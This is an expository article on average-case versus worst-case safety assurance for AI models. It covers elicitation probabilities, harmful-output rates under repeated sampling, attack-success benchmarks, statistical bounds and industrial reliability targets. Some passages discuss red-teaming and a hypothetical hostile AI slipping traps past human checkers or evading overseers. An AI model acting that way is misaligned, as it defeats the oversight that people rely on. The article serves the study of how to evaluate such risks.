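# Worst-case and average-case assurance in the evaluation of AI systems

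## Two standards for showing that an AI system is safe

Average-case assurance and worst-case assurance are two standards for judging evidence that an AI system is safe. Under the average-case standard, the evidence must show that the system rarely fails on the inputs it normally receives. Under the worst-case standard, it must show that no input within a stated set makes the system fail badly, regardless of who chose the input or why. The standards require different tests, and a system can meet the average-case standard by a wide margin while falling far short of the worst-case standard.

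### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation of an AI model is an organised test of what the model does or of what people can do with it, a distinction that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University draws in an explainer for policymakers. Benchmarks test what the model does by grading many models' answers to a standard set of questions. Red-teaming and uplift studies test what people can do with the model. In red-teaming, testers try to get past a model's safeguards, while uplift studies compare how people manage a task with and without the model. All of these methods measure proxies. For example, evaluators don't carry out a biological attack to test for biological risk, so they measure something easier to test, such as whether the model gives an accurate laboratory protocol, and infer the risk from that.

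Evaluators have to define a failure before they can count failures. For harmful requests, the definition is usually a grading rule that another language model applies to each response. The rule may be a score above a threshold, a list of yes/no questions, or the presence of a keyword. Evaluators also have to decide what counts as one trial, which could be a response, a conversation, an agent's run or a whole red-team campaign. This choice substantially changes the failure rate. If each response independently has a one in a thousand chance of failing, about 2 percent of twenty-response conversations will contain a failure.

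### Why one prompt can pass and later fail

Much conventional software returns the same output whenever it receives the same input, but a language model may not. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A token is a piece of text roughly the size of a word. The software around the model picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response is complete. It can take the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding, or it can draw at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt may produce a different response on a second attempt.

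The difference matters for safety testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks to get around the safeguards. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. Qwen2.5-7B had the same share as Llama-3.1-8B on the greedy test, but the two differed by ten percentage points under repeated sampling.

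The larger figures warrant some caution because a grading model decided which answers were harmful, and even very rare grading mistakes can distort a count of "at least one in 10,000." Still, a single answer per prompt is a poor guide to what the prompt can produce.

For a fixed prompt, the useful quantity is therefore the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

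### The two definitions

Let x be an input and p(x) its elicitation probability. Let D be the distribution of inputs a system receives, so that D(x) is x's share of traffic. Let ε be the highest level of failure the evaluator will accept.

The average-case claim is:

P(failure) = Σ D(x) · p(x) ≤ ε, summing over all inputs x

The worst-case claim is:

p(x) ≤ ε for every x in S

The left side of the first inequality is the failure rate, the probability that a trial ends in failure when its input is drawn from D. Each input therefore counts in proportion to its probability under D. The second inequality does not involve D. It uses a set S that the evaluator specifies, such as ten thousand listed questions or every message that a person with an ordinary account could send. A single input in S that violates the limit makes the claim false, however rarely that input occurs in practice. A variant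 limits the severity of the failure instead of its probability.

Assurance is evidence that an inequality holds. A model may satisfy either inequality without anyone being able to show that it does.

The worst-case claim is stronger. If p(x) ≤ ε for every input in S, and S contains every input in D, then the average over D is also at most ε. The converse is false, because an average of at most ε allows some inputs to fail every time, as long as together they make up no more than ε of the traffic. More generally, by Markov's inequality, the share of traffic with an elicitation probability of t or higher is at most ε/t. If ε is one in a million, up to two inputs in every million could fail half the time or more.

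Whether this gap matters depends mainly on who picks the input. When ordinary users send whatever they need, inputs arrive by chance and D describes them. An attacker can choose the input that serves their purpose and send it as often as they like, so its low probability under D no longer protects anyone. Traffic can also shift without any hostility, for instance when people copy an unusual prompt from one another, and an average measured on last month's inputs then no longer describes current use.

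### A model that fails on one input in a million

Suppose a model always fails on one input, which makes up a millionth of its traffic, and never fails on anything else. A tester who draws 1,000 inputs at random from the traffic has a 99.9 percent chance of seeing no failure. With 100,000 inputs, the chance is still about 90 percent. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, so this model would pass most tests that people run.

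At a billion queries a day it would also fail about 1,000 times a day. Chatterji and colleagues counted 2.627 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. If each message counts as a trial, the same failure rate would give about 2,600 failures a day. A person who knows an input that triggers the failure can also make the model fail whenever they want.

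A second model might fail with probability one in a million on every input. It would have the same failure rate as the first, about 1,000 failures a day at a billion queries, and a test that draws a fresh input for each trial could not distinguish the two. But the second model would be much harder for an opponent to exploit, because no input would work better than any other and the first failure would take a million attempts on average. The highest elicitation probability is 1 for the first model and 0.000001 for the second.

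If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to np, the expected number of failures, only when np is small. Angell and colleagues treat the two as equal for a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and get 1 for both. The expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent.

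### An average over hostile prompts is still an average

Many safety results look like worst-case evidence. Evaluators run a model on a list of hostile prompts and report the attack success rate, which is the share of those prompts that produced the failure being tested for. Because the prompts are attacks, readers can easily take a low rate as proof that the model resists attack.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for risks to national security and public safety, shows how such a figure is calculated. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues built it from 1,010 expert-written prompts on three subjects: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes/no questions about whether a response gives actionable help. Three language models answer each question by majority vote, and the percentage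 of "yes" answers is the response's score. The Average Risk Score is the mean over all the prompts. In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05. Scores on Scale AI's leaderboard, which now includes many newer models, range from 8.24 to 74.39.

The score is a mean percentage of graded answers, which differs slightly from an attack success rate, but the same reasoning applies to both. A score of about 14 could come from a model that gives one "yes" in seven on every prompt, or from a model that complies fully with one prompt in seven and refuses the rest. The second model's safeguards fail completely on some prompts, but both models have the same mean score.

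A figure of this kind is an average-case measurement over a list of attacks, which is a harder distribution than ordinary traffic. The worst prompt on the list must do at least as much damage as the average prompt, so a high score is enough to refute a claim that the model withstands every prompt of this type. A low score does not establish the claim, because it does not directly measure the damage done by the worst prompt on the list and is even weaker evidence about prompts that are not on it.

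That second gap is wide because the list of prompts stays fixed while an opponent adapts. Scale AI's red-teamers developed their prompts against a range of leading models. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody tuned the prompts to the weaknesses of the model under test. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rephrasings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

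A larger or more varied list of tasks still yields the same kind of evidence. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) contains 1,235 adversarial tasks and varies both the language, English or Korean, and the cultural setting, American or Korean. Evaluators can use it to find out whether safeguards are weaker on average in one language than in the other, but that comparison does not identify the weakest point in either language.

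Fixed lists of attacks give a reasonable estimate of what happens when people send similar attacks and do not persist, as many would-be abusers may do. Evaluators are wrong to report this estimate as a limit on what a determined opponent could achieve.

The term "worst-query risk" can cause a related confusion. Jones and colleagues use it for the highest elicitation probability among n queries sampled from a given distribution. This maximum is closer to the worst case than a mean is, but it covers only the n sampled queries and tends to rise as n grows. An opponent can also choose queries from outside the distribution.

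### Where the standards come from

Average-case assurance comes from reliability engineering. Engineers use failure rates for software even though a program does not wear out as a valve does and is either right or wrong on any given input. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The program's surroundings feed it a random sequence of inputs, and some of these trigger its design flaws, so errors occur at random even though the program itself is fixed. If each input has the same probability p of causing a failure, the chance of any failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used above.

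Regulators and engineers can then write a requirement as a number. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives two examples: one failure per thousand demands for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, and one per billion flight hours for aircraft flight control. Targets per hour translate into severe targets per input. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that handles ten inputs a second is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its failure rate per input has to stay below three in a quadrillion.

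Worst-case assurance comes from computer security and cryptography, where an attacker is trying to cause a failure. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe a British bank that stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the magnetic strip of the cash card so that its machines could work offline. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card encoder wrote another person's account number on his own card, typed his own PIN and withdrew the other person's money. Honest customers do not re-encode their cards, so the failure rate under the bank's normal input distribution was practically zero, and any number of ordinary withdrawals could have gone through without exposing the flaw.

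*Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts two imaginary computers. Murphy's goes wrong by accident, while Satan's gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses the same contrast to distinguish reliable programs, which must survive random faults, from secure ones, which must survive an intelligent adversary. Defending against an adversary is hard even when the system to check is tiny. The protocols that Anderson and Needham discuss consist of about two to five messages, yet one flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another, in a protocol of Needham's own, for seventeen.

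Cryptographers responded by changing their assumptions. In *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich (2019) argues that a designer is justified in making assumptions only about the adversary's computing power. He says the designer cannot rely on the "typical" state of the environment, because the adversary will try to push it into untypical ones, and that it makes no sense to guess the adversary's strategy. Writers on AI safety later borrowed this outlook, and *AI safety mindset* extends it to cases where the AI system itself might find an unforeseen route to failure.

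Cryptography also has a strict definition of negligible probability, which in Goldreich's account requires that an event remain rare after any feasible number of repetitions. The same condition applies directly to language models, because they sample their responses randomly and an attacker gets a new draw each time he resends a prompt. An elicitation probability of one in a thousand, which may look small on a test report, gives an attacker who sends the prompt a thousand times a 63 percent chance of getting the response he wants at least once.

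## Choosing a standard and writing the claim to be tested

No test can refute the claim "the model is safe", because it doesn't specify which result would count against it. An evaluator has to start with a narrower claim that specifies the failure, the trial, the inputs, the threat model, the tolerated rate, the confidence level and the period covered. The table fills in these parts for a hypothetical chat assistant that answers a billion queries a day and whose developer worries that it might explain how to make a nerve agent.

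| Part of the claim | Average-case version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A response with complete, workable instructions for making a nerve agent, as judged by two chemists | The same |
| Trial | One response | One response |
| Inputs | Queries that touch on nerve agents, in the proportions of the last 90 days' traffic | Every conversation that a person with an ordinary account could hold |
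| Threat model | Ordinary users who do not try to get past the safeguards | A chemistry graduate with one account, no access to the model's weights and 1,000 attempts |
| Tolerated rate | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per response | An elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ for any input |
| Confidence level | 99 percent | 99 percent that the search would have found an input over the limit |
| Period | Six months, or until the developer changes the model or its safeguards | The same |

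A prompt that produces the instructions in about 2% of attempts would refute the worst-case claim but not necessarily the average-case claim.

Leaving out any part of the claim makes the result hard to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as on the model.

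Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example of leaving unclear what counts as one trial. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had sampled and scored five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but it reported failures by prompt. The failure rate per response matters because users receive responses, and readers cannot work it out from these figures. Trials can also be miscounted in red-team campaigns. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert who adapts each one to the last reply as one trial.

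The inputs need the same care. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A clean result on one distribution does not limit the failure rate on another unless the evaluator can argue for a link between them, because the failures may occur on inputs that are rare in the test but common in use. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmarks may be much closer to real attacks.

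Kaur also recommends that evaluators register the harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria before release decisions. Otherwise a developer can run the test and then pick a claim that the result supports.

### How much damage one failure can do

The choice of standard depends partly on whether anyone can absorb and correct a failure. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period is much longer than the developers need to collect new data and retrain it. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

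Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most utility that a single decision can lose, and k the number of decisions that pass before the system can be retrained on what happened. The goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times ρk√T. The shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks the longer the system runs. The bound is meaningful only when ρk, the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple (convex) training problems. For neural networks, Christiano argues only that it is reasonable to expect something similar.

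He was writing about training, but ρk is also a useful rough check for an evaluator. If a shop's assistant can refund up to $50 per request without approval, and handles 10,000 requests before the shop notices and fixes a fault, the shop can lose at most $500,000, even if customers learn how to trick the assistant. A shop that can absorb this loss can settle for an average-case claim, and it can reduce the possible loss by lowering the cap or checking the records more often. The developer of the chat assistant has no comparable option, because retraining the model does not take back instructions for a nerve agent once somebody has them.

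A system can cause harm even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps, and argues that this world could still deteriorate badly if people did not understand the steps. An average-case test can likewise miss this kind of harm when its graders cannot recognise a bad decision.

High stakes call for a very low tolerated failure rate, but not necessarily for the worst-case standard. An air crash is irreversible, yet aviation regulators rely heavily on failure rates, because hazards such as worn parts and bad weather don't involve an adversary searching for an aircraft's weak points.

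### Whether something is searching for the failure

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates several reasons for assuming the worst about AI that people often conflate. One is that something is optimizing against you. If an unaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps, Shlegeris expects the AI to find a trap they miss. He expects this even if only a small share of the possible actions would be disastrous, because the AI chooses among them. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that there is no adversarial selection, that the bad actions do not exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. Adversarial selection is the situation that calls for the worst-case standard, and an evaluator can use those replies as a list of what the evidence would have to show.

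A random process that mostly yields bad outcomes is a different problem. Shlegeris's example is stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. It isn't designed to find dangerous models, so if half of the models it might find were aligned, there would be an even chance of getting an aligned one. The evaluator then needs to estimate how common dangerous models are, and knowing only that one is possible is of little help. Shlegeris says he confused these two arguments himself until shortly before he wrote the post.

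One reviewer of the post complained that it lists replies to a charge of implausibility without bringing out deep differences between the arguments. These differences matter a lot for testing. If developers could remove nine-tenths of the dangerous models that training might produce, they would cut the risk to about a tenth. But a hostile model could still get past its overseers after developers removed nine-tenths of the ways to do so, because it could use one of the rest.

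Shlegeris's other reasons have less to do with the choice of standard:

- Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that survives this assumption also works in easier cases. An evaluator can choose a harsh threat model for the same reason, for example by telling red-teamers exactly how the safeguards work. A pass then covers weaker attackers too, but a fail leaves open whether weaker attackers would succeed.
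- Many unlikely mishaps can add up. A hundred independent mishaps, each with a chance of one in a thousand, have almost a 10 percent chance of producing at least one. The evaluator therefore has to divide the tolerated rate among all the failures on the list.
- People tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which is a reason to leave a margin.
- Researchers may want to work on the scenarios where they can make the most difference. This helps them choose projects but has no bearing on what a test result means.

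Shlegeris includes Phuong's suggestion to ask separately when people should believe that things will go badly and when they should concentrate on the cases where things do. The choice of standard for a finished system depends on the first question. A public chat service receives both ordinary questions and deliberate attacks, so its developer needs both claims in the table.

### Deriving the tolerated rate from use

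The average-case limit depends on how much people use the system. If the developer will accept an expected E failures in a period with N trials, the failure rate must be no higher than E/N. For example, a system that receives a billion queries a day receives 3.65 × 10¹¹ a year. To keep the expected number of catastrophic outputs below 0.01 a year, the rate must stay below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per query. The chance of at least one such output in a year is then also below 1 percent.

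Very few of those queries concern nerve agents. Suppose one in a million does and the others cannot cause the failure. That leaves 365,000 relevant queries a year, or 1,000 a day, and the failure rate within this group may be as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

Both figures describe the same yearly risk, but they lead to very different tests. A tester who samples from all traffic uses 999,999 of every million trials on queries that cannot fail. Sampling only from the relevant group cuts the number of failure-free trials needed by a factor of a million, from about a hundred trillion to about a hundred million.

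The saving depends on the other queries being harmless. If they produced the failure once in ten trillion queries, they would add 0.0365 expected failures a year, more than three times the whole allowance. An attacker may also disguise a request about nerve agents as a question about storing pesticides, which could put it in the untested group. The evaluator needs a good reason to believe that the untested queries cannot produce the failure, and a topic classifier not flagging them is a weak reason when people are trying to evade it.

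Expected failures also rise with traffic. An almost sixfold increase, like the one Chatterji and colleagues counted for ChatGPT, would turn 0.01 expected failures a year into nearly 0.06 even if the model did not change. This is one reason to limit the period a claim covers.

For the worst-case claim, the attacker's number of attempts replaces traffic. If he has 1,000 attempts, an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁵ gives him about a 1 percent chance of success, which is the basis for the limit in the table. But if a hundred people share the prompt and each try it 1,000 times, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. A threat model that covers only one person would therefore be too narrow for a prompt that people can post online.

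### Targets in aviation and industry

Other industries publish explicit targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ties the tolerated rate of a failure to its severity. The limit on average probability per flight hour is around 10⁻³ for minor failures, 10⁻⁵ for major failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous failures (which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people), and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures (which kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft).

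The 10⁻⁹ figure came from fairly rough estimates. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of such accidents. That gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Analysing every hazard against a joint limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed there were no more than 100 such failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the values because safety in service has been acceptable.

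Besides meeting the probability limit of 10⁻⁹, an aircraft manufacturer has to show that no single failure leads to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, apart from narrow exceptions. This is a worst-case claim about the set of single failures, so one counterexample refutes it. The FAA adds that meeting the limit is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

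In other industries, engineers use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for a safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. The per-demand ranges below are from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by The 61508 Association, a group of companies that apply the standard. The hourly ranges are from a glossary by the software company itemis.

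| Level | Average probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand column is for functions needed at most once a year. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that engineers use hourly rates for functions in more frequent or continuous use, and that 10⁻⁹ per hour is the lowest rate anyone may claim. *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, by the equipment maker Omron, notes that IEC 61508 does not prescribe a level for any particular application. Engineers work out the level from a hazard analysis.

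All of these targets look much looser than 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, mainly because the units differ. For the chat service as a whole, 0.01 failures a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would fall within SIL 1, the least demanding level. A fleet of aircraft that flew ten million hours a year would also have 0.01 expected occurrences a year of a failure condition at the 10⁻⁹ limit. The chat service's target is therefore not unusually strict by industrial standards, and the figure per query is tiny because the service handles so many queries.

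The comparison has limits. The 61508 Association's calculations cover random hardware failures, and even for these the results depend heavily on assumptions. In its worked example, a pressure-protection function has a failure probability of 1.29 × 10⁻³ per demand. Allowing for more failures with a shared cause and for maintenance tests that miss some faults raises the figure to 3.39 × 10⁻³. For systematic faults, HSE looks instead to a well-managed development process, independence between systems and diverse technology. A model's tendency to answer a certain prompt harmfully is closer to a systematic fault, because every copy of the model has it, so a second copy is a poor backup for the first.

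### How costs determine the evidence required

A tolerated rate does not tell a decision-maker how strong the evidence must be before release. Kaur derives this from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The test result multiplies these odds by Λ, the probability of that result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. Release has the lower expected cost if the new odds, O₀Λ, are no higher than 1/L. The result therefore has to satisfy:

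Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L · O₀)

Kaur considers a regulator who regards a wrong release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe. The threshold τ is then 0.01, so the result must be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If acceptable models almost always pass the test, unsafe ones must pass no more than about one time in a hundred, which corresponds to the 99 percent confidence level in the table. The usual 95 percent level suits a regulator who regards a wrong release as only about 20 times as bad as a needless delay.

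The calculation becomes harder when the acceptable and unsafe rates are close together. If the unsafe rate is 1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.5 percent, Kaur's regulator needs 915 prompts without a failure. But a model that fails 0.5 percent of the time would pass that test only about once in a hundred tries. An evaluator who wants such models to pass has to use a larger test and allow some failures.

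Losses affect the amount of testing less than the tolerated rate does. Starting from even odds, raising L from 100 to a million triples the number of clean prompts required, while dividing both rates by 100 multiplies it by about 100.

The prior odds are probably the easiest part to dispute. With L at 100, a developer who puts the odds of an unsafe model at 1 to 99 gets a threshold of 0.99 and can release on almost no evidence. A critic who starts from even odds would require the same test to shift the odds a hundredfold. Kaur's reporting template calls for publishing the cost ratio and the prior odds along with the threshold, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own figures.

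## Measuring a failure rate on ordinary inputs

To test an average-case claim, an evaluator draws inputs that represent ordinary use, fixes the scoring rule, runs the system, counts the failures, and reports an upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the count. The last two steps are simple arithmetic. Most serious mistakes happen in the earlier steps, and the arithmetic does not reveal them.

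For the hypothetical chat assistant, the evaluator would draw queries at random from the last 90 days of logs. If the evaluator picked interesting queries instead, the measured failure rate might differ from the rate on ordinary queries. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in the other.

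The evaluator should write the scoring rule before reading any responses, because it is tempting to excuse a borderline failure afterwards. The test should use the same system prompt, filters and sampling settings as the public service. The evaluator also has to set the number of trials in advance, because a developer who keeps adding trials until the bound looks good enough can no longer claim the stated confidence level.

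### The rule of three

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

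p ≈ 3/n

If a system is tested on n inputs and never fails, we can be 95 percent confident that its true failure rate is at most 3/n, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing no failures. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal.

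If a model answers 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench suite, without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 percent, or about one failure in 174 responses. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14 percent, or one in 701. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million prompts without a failure.

When there are failures, the evaluator can use the one-sided upper bound of the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, which is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed is 5 percent. In 520 trials, the bound is 0.57 percent with no failures, about 0.9 percent with one, and about 1.5 percent with three. An evaluator who wants to show a rate below one in a million and expects one failure would need about 4.7 million trials, compared with 3 million if there are none.

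Kaur calculates a two-sided 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the Claude 2 result of 4 flagged prompts out of 328. The observed rate was 1.2 percent, so the true rate per prompt could plausibly have been a quarter of that or two and a half times as high. Anthropic could have published the interval without collecting more data, since it depends only on the two counts.

These formulas assume that the trials are drawn at random from the inputs the claim covers. A red team chooses its inputs, so if it finds no failures, that result needs a different interpretation.

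### What public test suites can detect

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. The table gives the probability that a model has no failures, for several true failure rates and numbers of prompts.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
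| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Testing with AdvBench's 520 prompts would almost certainly reveal a failure in a model that fails once in a hundred responses, but a model that fails once in a thousand would pass more often than not. To keep the chance of a mistaken pass below 5 percent, the evaluator needs 299 prompts for the first model and about 3,000 for the second. Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts for the first, and none has enough for the second.

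Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a bound for one. Kaur simulated a comparison between a model that fails 1 percent of the time and a version that fails half as often. The chance of detecting the improvement ranged from 14.9 percent for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3 percent for SafetyBench, with 2,100. Reaching the usual 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts per model. If the first model failed 8 percent of the time, half of the suites would be large enough to reach 80 percent.

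These calculations concern the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the failure rates, using the few published estimates, and applied the same ones to every suite. The suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest contains safe prompts that a model should not refuse, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The results therefore do not rank the suites by quality or show how often any particular model fails.

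Kaur's method of updating the odds that a model is unsafe gives another measure of what these suites can do. In the regulator's example, an unsafe model fails on 1 percent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5 percent. At those rates, a run of 520 prompts with no failures divides the odds by about 14. A run with one failure also lowers the odds, because an unsafe model would have produced about five. If both rates are ten times lower, a run with no failures divides the odds by only 1.3, and a single failure raises them.

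Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a generous upper limit on a test's size. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe rate, and the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure could not halve the odds that the model is unsafe. To assess rarer failures, evaluators have to extrapolate beyond their sample, which requires further assumptions.

### The limit for very high reliability

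Aviation engineers ran into this limit decades before AI developers did. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before its first failure. Observing that failure would take more than 1.1 million years with a single copy. It would still take 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and a single failure is too little data for a reliable estimate.

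One possible shortcut is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its testers removed faults. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults would almost never cause a failure.

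Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After the 130th failure, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers find and fix frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out by testing except another long run without failures. AI developers face the same problem, since they often retrain a model after finding a failure and then have a slightly different model to test.

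Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after a run without failures. An observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees the system run for a time t₀ without failing should put the probability that it survives a further time t at:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion failure-free hours require first observing a billion failure-free hours. The same calculation gives a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/t₀, which agrees with the rule of three.

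An observer can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a developer's record could justify such a belief. If all n of the developer's previous products met the target, and the observer had no prior view of the development method, the probability that the next product will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing the target. The estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which they considered optimistic for software. They judged that combining a good record with a clean test helps, but not dramatically.

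These results still hold, but they are stated in operating hours, and time often doesn't limit tests of a language model. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can measure very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs and processes them quickly. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. A developer can run many copies of a language model in parallel, and a service that handles a billion queries a day produces 3 million responses in less than five minutes.

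The supply of suitable inputs limits testing of the chat assistant. The claim about nerve agents requires a failure rate of at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, and supporting it with 99 percent confidence takes about 170 million trials without a failure. At 1,000 relevant queries a day, the service would need more than 450 years to collect that many. The evaluator could reuse each real query many times or have a model write new ones, but reused queries are not independent, and model-written ones may not resemble real use.

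Engineers in industrial safety still use statistical testing where they can. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends it for software, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, but also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Driverless cars face the same problem, and they have now been used enough to settle part of it. No large driverless service existed in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* for the RAND Corporation. The report used American rates for 2013 to calculate how many miles of test driving would be needed to compare these cars with human drivers.

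| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

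The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three: 3 divided by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. They also warned that the human rate changes over time, having been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

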